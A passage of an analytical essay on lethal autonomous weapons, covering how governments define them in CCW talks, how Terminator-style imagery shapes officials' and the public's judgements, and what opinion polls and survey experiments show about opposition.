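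*The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, argues that Britain's "narrow and futuristic" definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the usual UN term) badly weakens its commitment not to develop them. Britain had given up only weapons that it did not expect anyone to be able to build. Watts similarly criticises the definition for setting a bar so high that no technology might ever reach it. He adds that it differed from many other states' definitions, which made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate.

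The objection seems stronger to me, because states can protect the Phalanx much more simply by defining autonomous weapons broadly and then exempting the defensive ones. The expert group's text allows for this by mentioning the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". It also proposes limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, most of which a ship's missile defences could probably meet.

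Defensive systems may need some scrutiny anyway. Watts reports that as air-defence crews have moved from controlling their systems to supervising them, they have sometimes appeared to lose track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets. If talks begin by declaring these systems irrelevant, diplomats lose decades of evidence about how supervision works in practice.

Bächle and Bareis (2025) also use a high threshold in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. They write that fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" are mostly a conceptual possibility and not a military reality. That is reasonable for weapons defined that way, but just before it they quote the American definition, which the Harpy met in the 1980s. A reader who applies their conclusion to the American definition will wrongly think that weapons like the Harpy do not exist.

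### What governments use now

Britain has since withdrawn the 2017 manual. In December 2023, the House of Lords committee that had heard evidence from Watts urged ministers to adopt a functional definition close to the American one. Ministers refused in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), saying they did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time".

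The British government said its main reason for having no official definition was that people in debates about autonomous weapons tend to treat one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Critics had long suspected that Britain chose its earlier definition with the legal consequences in mind, and the government was now unusually candid about considering them.

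The ministers' second reason was that the Lords' definition considers what a system could do, whatever limits its users place on it. A ban could therefore cover a weapon that its operators never allowed to act autonomously. This is a real problem for munitions that can run in more than one mode. But it justifies wording the definition carefully, perhaps by regulating the autonomous mode and its use, whereas the government used it to reject having a definition at all.

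The UK Government says that meaningful human control must apply throughout a weapon's life, and that the type of human involvement depends on the context. A fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Britain has dropped its earlier definition, which no weapon met, and has not replaced it with one of its own, but it keeps a general commitment to human control.

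Germany no longer treats autonomous weapons as remote. In a working paper for the CCW, Germany (2024) placed them among "today's most pressing and complex issues" in arms control and cited the enormous speed of technological change. That urgency would be hard to explain if only self-aware machines counted. According to the Dutch disarmament mission in Geneva (Government of the Netherlands), the CCW expert group treated these weapons as "a concern of the future" when it began work in 2017, and much has changed since.

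The clearest change is in the expert group's own text. Under the wording its members had provisionally accepted by 18 December 2025, a weapon does not have to kill anyone or understand anything to count as autonomous. Since the group works by consensus, no government blocked this wording, including those that had once preferred something narrower. The agreement is weak, however, because the GGE on LAWS says that nothing is final until everything is, and that governments may still change the description.

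China's position shows why the wording could be disputed again. In 2018 it told the CCW that a lethal autonomous weapon was, among other things, one that nobody could stop once it had started. Under that definition, a munition with an abort button would not qualify. The German foreign-policy institute SWP (2022) noted that China supported regulation but that its narrow definition raised doubts about whether it wanted to be bound.

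The United States still uses the functional definition in the 2023 version of its directive. That version was due to stay valid for up to ten years, and Bächle and Bareis quoted it as current in 2025. So by the Review Conference in November 2026, the main military powers shared a provisional description that covered weapons people can build.

Even so, they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the states reluctant to accept binding rules, including the United States and Russia, as "countries that have the technology". A narrow definition had been one way to avoid a treaty, but a government that opposes new law can also argue that existing law is enough, as JURIST reported Russia did.

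### Skynet and Terminators at the Pentagon

Bächle and Bareis argue that because it is unclear what the term "autonomous weapons" covers, people interpret it using ideas they already have. For officials, as for everyone else, some of those ideas may come from films.

Russell told Crowder about meeting a "very senior" US Defense Department official some time before December 2017. The official said "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world, like Skynet. Russell had instead been trying to warn people that an attacker could launch as many of these weapons as it liked. He decided that if this official had not understood, probably nobody else had, which was part of why he made *Slaughterbots*.

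The official's answer was correct if "autonomous weapon" meant roughly what Germany later told the CCW it meant, because weapons of that kind did not exist and so posed no risk. Only Russell has told the story, and he does not name the official, so there is no way to know whether the man misunderstood the question or chose to answer an easier one. Either way, his own department's directive already defined the weapon without reference to self-awareness.

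Other senior people at the Pentagon used the film to warn about autonomous weapons. Reynolds (2023) collects several examples in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen once a machine with artificial intelligence could inflict mortal harm, how anyone would know what was in its mind, and what adversaries would do with the technology. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, worried more about speed. He asked "how would we respond" if "our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to make decisions faster, even bad ones.

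Neither man called the weapons impossible, and Work's question makes sense only if a rival could build them. Selva's mention of a mind is closer to the film than to the directive, but it also raises a practical problem. The commander who launches a weapon needs to know how it will behave, and software that has learned from examples can be hard to predict, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

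Air Force Lieutenant General John Shanahan had the opposite problem from Russell's official. He told Congress that people who had not had a chance to try AI regarded it as science fiction. "We have to have people believe it's real and not just science fiction," he said. He was arguing for military AI, but campaigners for a ban could have said almost the same thing.

Reynolds is uneasy about this way of talking, though he does not accuse the officials of bad intent. People who picture a rival with Terminators may conclude that they must get some first to be safe. The picture also draws attention away from duller uses of AI that militaries already have, such as sorting surveillance data and informing decisions about targets. A link with a popular film is evidently a poor guide to whether a weapon will work. Reynolds recalls that the 1977 film *Star Wars* became associated with President Reagan's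 missile-defence programme, which people thought impossible with the technology of the time. David Parnas resigned from the programme's computing panel in 1985 because he doubted the software could be made trustworthy enough.

These examples show that officials could use the same film to dismiss the danger or to insist on it, but not how often they did either. Reynolds chose striking quotations, and nobody has counted how many officials discussed autonomous weapons without mentioning a film.

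### The "machine guardian" in American statements

Watts and Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, identified the stories about intelligent machines in the first two Terminator films, then looked for them in the written statements that the United States submitted to the CCW between 2014 and 2022. Their method was interpretive, so they read closely for themes and meanings and did not run an experiment or measure an effect.

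Watts and Bode found a hopeful story in the American papers, which they call the "machine guardian". In this story, autonomous weapons protect people from physical harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers, and use force more accurately than humans. The reprogrammed Terminator does much the same for John Connor in the second Terminator film. According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the machine needed only "the right programming" to go from assassin to protector. In the statements that Watts described to the House of Lords, the United States similarly argues that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians and help "effectuate" what commanders intend, and that nobody should stigmatise it.

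Watts and Bode conclude that both supporters and opponents of regulation can draw on the films, though people usually suppose that only critics of the weapons benefit from them. A government that presents the weapon as a guardian also shifts the debate from whether such a machine should exist to who programs it.

It is much less certain that the films influenced the American papers, because a government would promise protection, obedience and accuracy for almost any weapon it wanted to keep. American officers valued laser-guided bombs for their accuracy in Vietnam, more than ten years before the first film. The CNAS commentary makes all three promises for autonomous weapons without mentioning the Terminator: fewer civilian casualties, missions that follow the commander's intent, and machines that do not suffer from fatigue or combat stress.

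Interpretive research also depends on judgement. Watts and Bode chose which of the films' many stories to look for, and other readers might have chosen different ones or set a stricter standard for a match. Showing that the films influenced governments' arguments would require a comparison, for instance with American arguments for older weapons, or with the papers of governments whose diplomats grew up on other films. If the guardian appeared just as often there, the Terminator would be an unlikely source. Watts and Bode's conclusion that the films can serve both sides doesn't depend on the result of that comparison, because it requires only that the arguments resemble the films' stories.

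## Why a warning that resembles a film is easy to dismiss

Stuart Russell won't give an interview until the journalist agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. The media are "very fond of putting a Terminator on anything to do with artificial intelligence", he told the journalist Danny Fortson. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell objects that the pictures lead people to believe that autonomous weapons are science fiction and that the problem is Skynet "becoming conscious, hating humans, and trying to kill us all".

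These are separate mistakes, and correcting one may not correct the other. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons are imaginary might reconsider after seeing a wrecked drone with a target-recognition computer inside. The same wreck could reassure someone who expects the danger to come from a machine becoming conscious, because the drone never was. That person may be very frightened of AI, but a weapons treaty would not address what they fear.

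Russell is reporting his impression from years of talks and interviews. He has not measured how many people make either mistake, or whether they got it from the pictures or from the films themselves. He also does not explain how resembling a film leads people to dismiss a warning. The person giving the warning may lose credibility, or the listener may laugh, assume the danger is far off, or respond to a claim that is easier to rebut.

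### Losing standing

The term "science-fictionalisation" comes from the article *Sovereignty and the UFO* (Wendt and Duvall, 2008). The two political scientists ask why governments and scientists have made so little effort to find out what UFOs are. They argue that a taboo keeps people in authority from investigating whether UFOs are alien spacecraft, which they don't claim is true but say nobody has ruled out. They list the "science fictionalization" of UFOs in the media among the practices that maintain the taboo, but don't develop the idea. The list also includes official inquiries that had rejected the alien explanation in advance, government secrecy, and the everyday dismissal of anyone who shows a public interest in UFOs. This dismissal leads people to censor themselves, which Wendt and Duvall describe with a borrowed term, "spiral of silence".

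Science-fictionalising autonomous weapons means treating them as fantasy, so that people who raise the issue seriously lose standing. An engineer may have good evidence that a drone can pick its own targets, but a colleague who smiles at the words "killer robots" makes the engineer look foolish without examining that evidence. If enough engineers keep quiet as a result, outsiders will see that few serious people seem worried and may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016), a study based on interviews with leading campaigners against autonomous weapons, cites the UFO article.

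Most of Wendt and Duvall's theory does not carry over to autonomous weapons. They explain the taboo by arguing that modern states depend on the assumption that only humans can rule, which a possible alien visitor would threaten. Autonomous weapons pose no such threat, nor have states ignored them. States have bought some, written directives about them and met in Geneva to discuss them since 2014. Thousands of AI researchers also signed the open letter of 2015. The theory was notorious when it was new. Good Authority, a political science blog, linked to one blogger's reaction, "and this passes for scholarship".

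Ridicule can discourage people from discussing a subject. But many claims about flying saucers have deserved ridicule, so being ridiculed is not evidence that a claim is right.

### Putting the danger off

Temporal distancing means granting that a danger is possible but placing it so far in the future that nothing needs to be done now. The Russian ambassador combined it with science-fictionalisation in 2017, when he called autonomous weapons science fiction and then said they were 25 or 30 years away. The two remarks don't fit together well, since a fantasy has no arrival date. If the weapons are 25 years away, delegates need to work out whether that is long enough to prepare.

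The CCW's talks began in 2014 and are due to run until 2028, with no treaty guaranteed at the end. A diplomat who sincerely believed the ambassador's forecast could still have wanted to start early.

Waiting to regulate a weapon has some merit, because rules written long before it exists may describe the wrong weapon. States have also banned weapons that had already been built. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the 2015 letter, points out in The Conversation that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the UN ban took effect in 1998. But a government that prefers to wait has to say what it is waiting for, and "in 25 years" usually doesn't specify that.

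### Answering an easier claim

Walsh was replying to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had argued against a ban a few days after the letter appeared. One of Galliott's four arguments, in Walsh's summary, was that the real worry is the development of sentient robots. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and did not discuss sentience. Walsh was thinking of swarms of armed quadcopters, and he said the technology for them was practically on the shelves of hardware stores. A reader who took the letter to be about sentient robots could reject it on the grounds that nobody knows how to build one.

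The Terminator story is easier to refute than the warning it replaces because it includes more claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 90% chance that armies will use weapons that select human targets, a 5% chance that such weapons would then become conscious, and a 20% chance that conscious ones would turn on humanity. The whole story then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009, or just under 1%. This person can confidently dismiss the film's story and still expect armies to use the weapons. The mistake is to treat the 1% as the probability that the weapons will be used.

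People can make this substitution in good faith. Galliott also argued that armed forces already had such weapons, so he was not calling them imaginary. He gave the Phalanx gun on Australian warships as an example, and Walsh replied that the letter covered only offensive weapons. A newspaper reader who followed both men might well have been unsure what the campaign wanted to ban. The Pentagon official who reassured Russell about Skynet also answered the easier claim.

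### Laughing at it

Claims that sound absurd are often false, but a sense of absurdity misleads when it comes from the picture a claim brings to mind rather than from the claim itself. In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) recorded this in 20 focus groups they ran with 133 people in England and Wales on genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. A participant called Olive said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it brought to mind monster carrots chasing people down the street. Another giggled at a novel in which tiny robots struggle to break into a car, and wondered why they didn't go through the keyhole. Someone else worried that a company could sell farmers a crop that works only with the company's own chemicals. The carrots have no bearing on that worry, but anyone who has just laughed at them may be less willing to consider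 it.

Of the three technologies, nanotechnology had the strongest links to science fiction in these discussions and caused the least concern, while GM crops had the weakest links and caused the most. This pattern is consistent with the idea that resemblance to fiction makes a warning less frightening, but three technologies are too few to establish it. People also have a more direct reason to care about GM food because they eat it. And much of the fiction that participants remembered about nanotechnology was pleasant, such as the tiny robots that heal an android in *Star Trek*.

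One group, made up of Muslim women, did have strong reservations about nanotechnology. They mentioned science-fiction images of technology that identifies people on sight, and immediately connected these images with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fictional image seems to have supported their fear because it matched their own experience. Other participants who took a story's warning seriously also justified their concern with real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease and the atomic bomb.

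### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, come closer to the subject of AI weapons, though they asked about AI and robots in general. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or working in IT. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. This let them compare the futures students could imagine with the ones they believed would happen.

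Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting, although 45 said they did not like the genre. For many, *The Terminator* was the first thing that came to mind when they imagined a bad future. About a third used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student described the worst future as "Like the Matrix!", referring to the 1999 film in which machines keep humans captive in a simulated world. She said she didn't expect things to happen that way, but it was the first image she had. Another student had never seen *The Terminator* but thought it had influenced him anyway.

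The students found good futures harder to picture. They mostly described slightly better versions of the present, with robots doing the dishes and houses that respond to voice commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of them had referred to it unprompted. Those seven may still have been right about themselves, because someone can mention a film without being influenced by it. Olive, for example, mentioned Frankenstein to make fun of him. The interviewers had also asked the students to describe a terrible future involving robots, and it's hard to think of one without thinking of a film.

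Of the 60 students, only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Nearly everyone else thought the stories contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. These students typically placed the dark futures 100 to 200 years away, temporal distancing on a much larger scale than the ambassador's. If the sample is any guide, people who hear a warning that sounds like a film are less likely to say "that's impossible" than "perhaps, but not in my lifetime". A few students found the films so negative that they became more hopeful about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect".

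By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Using the programs made the films seem exaggerated to some students and more believable to others. Different students took part in each round, so some of the change may reflect who was interviewed.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI "precisely because they resemble sci-fi plots". Of their ideas, this one matters most for autonomous weapons, but they inferred it and did not test whether a real warning's resemblance to a film made the students doubt it. The sample was small and was not representative even of Hungarians. The students were young, educated city-dwellers, who may be less afraid of AI than older people and have probably seen more dystopian films.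 Their films were almost all Western, so people who grew up on other stories might respond differently. A student's belief that a robot uprising is 150 years away also doesn't show what that student thinks about a drone that finds a tank by itself.

### "It is in a film, so it will not happen"

Few people would state the argument this baldly, but it is easier to examine in steps:

1. The warning describes something that happens in a film.
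2. The film's writers made it up.
3. Things that writers make up do not happen.
4. So what the warning describes will not happen.

The second premise is true, but the first is usually only partly true. *The Terminator* has a weapon that selects its own targets, but it also has time travel and a computer that tries to exterminate humanity, and a warning about drones includes neither.

A warning can resemble a film and still be right. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown at a California nuclear plant, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, an official tells a reporter that an explosion could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 140,000 people left the area, according to WHYY's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily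 foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster*. The studio withdrew the film from some cinemas to avoid seeming to profit from the accident.

One striking coincidence shows little more than that "never" is wrong. A more careful sceptic would say that most things in science-fiction films don't happen, so a danger's appearance in one is evidence against it. That claim can be quantified.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that, within ten years, armies will use palm-sized drones that recognise faces. Before they consider any film, their prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. They then remember that such drones appear in a film. Their new odds should be the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that films would show the drones if they were coming, divided by the chance that films would show them if they were not.

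If film-makers are equally likely to show the drones either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. If they somewhat prefer things that won't happen, the ratio might be 0.8. The odds then fall to about 0.34, a probability of about 26%, so the film has lowered the estimate by about four percentage points. The estimate would fall from 30% to 3% only if film-makers were about 14 times as likely to show something that never happens as something that does.

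The same calculation works with 1,000 imagined dangers, of which 300 come true. If film-makers show 40% of those 300 and 50% of the other 700, the ratio is again 0.8.

| | Comes true | Never happens | Share that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a film | 120 | 350 | 26% |
| Not in any film | 180 | 350 | 34% |

The sceptic is right that most dangers shown in films (74%) never happen, but 66% of the dangers that no film has shown don't happen either. Quoting only the first figure makes a danger's appearance in a film look like much stronger evidence against it than it is.

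Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it could be above or below 1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has observed that film-makers rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, although it may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. This gives some reason to doubt the parts of a plot that are there for drama, but writers who set a story in the near future often borrow from real engineering. Direct evidence should count for far more. If investigators found something that was ten times as likely if the drones were coming as if they weren't, a probability of 30% would rise to 81%.

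People also don't apply the argument consistently. Participants in Hughes and Kitzinger's groups often disowned fears that came from science fiction, but readily said it had predicted mobile phones and face transplants. Nearly all their examples of fiction coming true were welcome developments.

### Treating a film as a precedent

It is also a mistake, for the same reason, to expect the danger because a film showed it. If film-makers are equally likely to show the drones whether or not they are coming, the estimate stays at 30%, however frightening the film. If film-makers are 1.25 times as likely to show the drones when they are coming as when they are not, the estimate rises only to about 35%.

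Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has spent much of his career warning about advanced AI, objects to comparisons with films in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that when he brings up AI, more than half the time people first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He doesn't think they believe the films. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But people ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" in the tone they would use about a war on another planet, treating the film as a historical case that might or might not repeat itself. Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. In an argument about a Vernor Vinge novel, he indignantly defended a character's abilities by saying that the man had lost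 most of his hardware, then remembered that the man did not exist.

His explanation is that a novelist cannot write "I don't know". A forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30% chance of being one type and a 20% chance of being another, but a writer has to put a specific weapon in a character's hands. The writer settles hundreds of such details, and the audience remembers them together under a single title. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very specific future from an enormous number, before finding any evidence that favors it over the others.

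Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. If a future is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones, it takes about 98 bits to make it one of four remaining candidates, and only a few more to make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed before "Will it be like the film?" is a sensible question. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to both believers and sceptics. Someone who answers "no, of course not" has considered one very specific future and learned almost nothing about the others.

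He also thinks that starting with *The Terminator* distorts the discussion even when everybody agrees that it's fiction. People begin to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and stop asking what kinds of machine anyone might build. His essay is an argument rather than a study, and it is about superhuman AI. Still, the students in Budapest behaved much as he describes, taking their first picture and most of the plot from films they did not believe.

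Fiction can still be useful, because a film can draw attention to a possibility that someone then checks by other means. Participants in Hughes and Kitzinger's study used fiction in roughly this way when they turned from a story to thalidomide.

### Good reasons for doubt

In the explanations so far, the fault lies with the listener or the film. But some people may doubt warnings about autonomous weapons for good reasons, and mention the Terminator only as a quick way to express that doubt.

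People who dismissed the warnings could point to forecasts such as the roboticists' "18 months, tops." Most people who heard it would have thought it predicted use in war, and so that it was wrong by years. It is reasonable to trust people less when their predictions seem to have failed. Careless retellings of the Libyan case gave attentive readers another reason for caution.

Inconsistent definitions also gave people a reason to doubt the experts. In the same few years, a member of the public could have heard that killer robots were decades away, that warships had carried them since the 1980s, and that they might never exist. Each statement was defensible under somebody's definition. A person who heard all three and decided that the experts didn't know what they were talking about would have been reacting to these contradictions rather than to a film.

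Scientists and policy makers had long blamed science fiction for public fear of new technology, but only one of Hughes and Kitzinger's 20 focus groups confused fact with fiction in the way the experts complained of. Most people who were worried had real events in mind. Kitzinger later called this kind of complaint the "sci-fi alibi", because it let experts explain away concerns they should have answered. Campaigners who blame the Terminator for public disbelief may be making a similar excuse, since blaming films is more comfortable than considering whether their own evidence was thin or their terms were muddled.

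Missed forecasts and vague terms are good reasons to be less confident, or to ask exactly which weapon is meant, but they do not justify the ambassador's certainty. He represented a government that opposed a treaty, and "science fiction" is a convenient phrase for someone who would have opposed it anyway.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same warning and adding a reference to the Terminator for one of them. If people doubt the warning because of poor forecasts and definitions, the reference should make little difference, while a precise definition and an honest account of past predictions should make more. Survey experiments have tried parts of this design. In a single conversation, asking a doubter what would change their mind may be enough. Someone who remembers the missed forecasts can name evidence, such as a confirmed attack or a drone with readable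 targeting code in its memory. Someone who is thinking of Skynet will probably ask for a self-aware machine, so a drone from Zaporizhzhia would not persuade them.

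## What the public thinks, and how much films have to do with it

Some people who favour autonomous weapons say films have frightened the public into opposing them, while Stuart Russell says films have led people to think the weapons are imaginary. Pollsters have gathered a lot of evidence about opposition but very little about disbelief, because they nearly always ask people whether they support the weapons rather than whether they think the weapons exist.

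### Do people think the weapons are real?

None of the polls described here asked whether anyone had built an autonomous weapon or used one in a war. They therefore can't show how much of the public thinks such weapons are imaginary, though some give hints.

The best-known poll may even have encouraged the idea. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) describes an online survey that Ipsos ran in 28 countries for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Before asking for an opinion, Ipsos explained that the UN was reviewing weapons that "would be capable of independently selecting targets", and contrasted them with "current day" drones. A careful reader would probably have concluded that the weapons did not exist yet, although the Harpy was already decades old. The answers therefore show what people thought of a weapon presented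 to them as hypothetical.

A British survey came closer to asking about belief, but it asked about robots from films. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, 2,000 adults read that films and television series portray intelligent robots that malfunction and kill humans, and were then asked how far away they felt this technology was. Forty-five per cent called it likely, 17% very likely and only 9% very unlikely. These answers give a likelihood when the question asked how far away the technology was, and a malfunctioning robot is not the same thing as a weapon. Still, few people ruled the danger out, even though the question mentioned films. The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest were similarly reluctant to call the stories impossible.

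*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain conducted in November and December 2022. About half of them answered questions on autonomous weapons, including whether they had heard of them before that day, which measures awareness rather than belief. People who had heard of the weapons tended to rate the benefits more favourably, relative to their concerns, than people who had not. One would expect the opposite if most of them had heard of the weapons through frightening films and the films had the effect critics suppose.

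American polls suggest that people doubt the weapons' reliability more than their existence. In February 2026 Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough to trust with life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. People can hold that view and still believe the weapons exist. In the same poll, 54% were "very concerned" about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, the same share as were very concerned about AI tracking people's activity online. People who thought the weapons were fantasy would presumably have worried about them less than about online tracking.

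*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within twenty years, and 43% thought it very likely. An attack "with AI" could mean hacking a power station, so this doesn't show that they expected autonomous weapons. But it does suggest that most Americans think of military AI as a real threat and not just as something in films.

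Many people have probably never thought about whether autonomous weapons exist. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed a little over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. When asked whether familiar stories about AI in war left out anything important, 43% of respondents in Japan and 31% in France answered that they did not know. The question was hard, and some people may not have wanted to type an answer, but the researchers concluded that people generally knew little about AI weapons. People who have never heard of the Harpy may just need to be told about it, while those who have decided that such weapons are a fantasy need a reason to reconsider. A poll on whether these weapons exist would need a "don't know" option to tell the two groups apart.

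### How many people oppose them

Polls on support and opposition are much more common. In most of them, a clear majority opposes autonomous weapons, but its size depends heavily on the question asked.

The Ipsos poll for Human Rights Watch is the third in a series. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), 56% opposed the weapons in January 2017 and 61% in late 2018. Opposition was still 61% two years later. In the latest survey, opponents outnumbered supporters in all of the 28 countries except India, where 56% supported using the weapons. The Indian sample was more urban, more educated or better off than the country as a whole, so it is a poor guide to what most Indians think. Opposition was strongest in Sweden, at 76%. Opposition also rose with age, from 54% of people under 35 to 69% of those between 50 and 74.

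*Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (Corpuz-Bosshart, 2015) reports a similar result from an earlier University of British Columbia survey, in which 67% of respondents wanted an international ban. The sample was weaker, with just over a thousand people from 54 countries, an average of about twenty per country.

The newest polls are American, and several date from a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In late February 2026, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader access to its models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters in March, and nearly half sided with the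 company. ITIF ran its poll on 25 February, during the dispute, but 56% of its respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

A third poll came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. Rocco, in *New Poll*, reports that 75% of respondents agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. Another question combined two issues by asking whether the military should have safeguards against using AI "for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). With that wording, someone who worried about surveillance and had no opinion on weapons would have had to answer yes.

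| Poll | When and who | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | November 2020 to January 2021, 20,505 people in 28 countries | Using autonomous weapons in war | 61% oppose, 21% support |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute | Late 2022, about half of 4,010 British adults | Whether the weapons are concerning | 71% somewhat or very concerned |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, United States | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% oppose, 39% support |
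| Vigers and Lall | Same survey | The same, if other countries develop them first | 32% oppose, 53% support |
| ITIF | February 2026, 1,976 US adults | What the US should do about AI-controlled weapons | 21% deploy them, 49% only research them, 13% not even research them |
| Rocco | 2026, United States | Whether lethal decisions should involve human judgment | 75% agree |

Gallup found less opposition than Ipsos did, but it asked about developing the weapons, while Ipsos asked about using them. People can want a government to understand these weapons but not fire them, as the largest group in ITIF's poll did. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) highlighted that support in Gallup's survey, released in September 2025, rose by 14 percentage points when people considered that other countries might get the weapons first.

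Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. Sixty-six per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% that they might fail technically and 24% that they would be illegal. A lawyer or an officer might raise any of these objections, and a machine uprising is not among the reasons Ipsos reported. This is weak evidence about the influence of films, because people choose from the reasons a pollster offers them.

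### Opinion about AI in general

Americans are divided about AI more broadly. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 41% expected advances in AI to worsen national security risks and 37% expected them to reduce those risks. In the same survey, 61% thought AI would improve American scientific research.

People who pictured AI mainly as Skynet would probably have been less hopeful. But these answers are weak evidence of what people think about weapons, because someone who expects AI to help scientists may still not want it to choose whom to kill.

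Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. The early Terminator films can't explain the decline by themselves, since they were just as available while opinion was improving.

### Testing whether films cause the opposition

Finding that people who oppose autonomous weapons have also seen *The Terminator* is weak evidence that the film influenced them, because nearly everyone has at least heard of it. To find out whether films make a difference, researchers need to compare people who are otherwise alike but differ in how much they have films in mind.

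Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether thinking about killer robots on screen makes people more hostile to the real weapons, in a survey experiment that they published in 2018 and describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several with killer robots in them. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about the films increases hostility, the first half should have been more opposed. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey made people more hostile.

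Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The label result matched Carpenter's earlier survey. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. Young and Carpenter concluded that legitimate fears about the weapons probably explain the opposition better than campaigners' language does.

The experiment found no significant effect, but the film questions might still have raised opposition by two or three points without the experiment detecting it. With about 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about six percentage points. The result is good evidence against the claim that films account for most of the opposition, but much weaker evidence against a small effect.

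Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This result is a correlation, because the researchers controlled who answered the film questions first but not how much science fiction people had watched. People who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy films that express that distrust. Or something else, such as an interest in technology, may lead the same people both to watch the films and to read about the weapons. Statistical adjustment can account for measured differences, such as age, but not for a distrust that nobody asked about.

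Opposition among these fans was even stronger when they answered the film questions first. This is better evidence that films affect their views, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, who were a small part of the sample, and differences in small groups are often due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it would barely change opinion in the whole population. If, to use invented numbers, one person in ten were a devoted fan and a reminder of the films turned 15% of fans against the weapons, overall opposition would rise by 1.5 percentage points.

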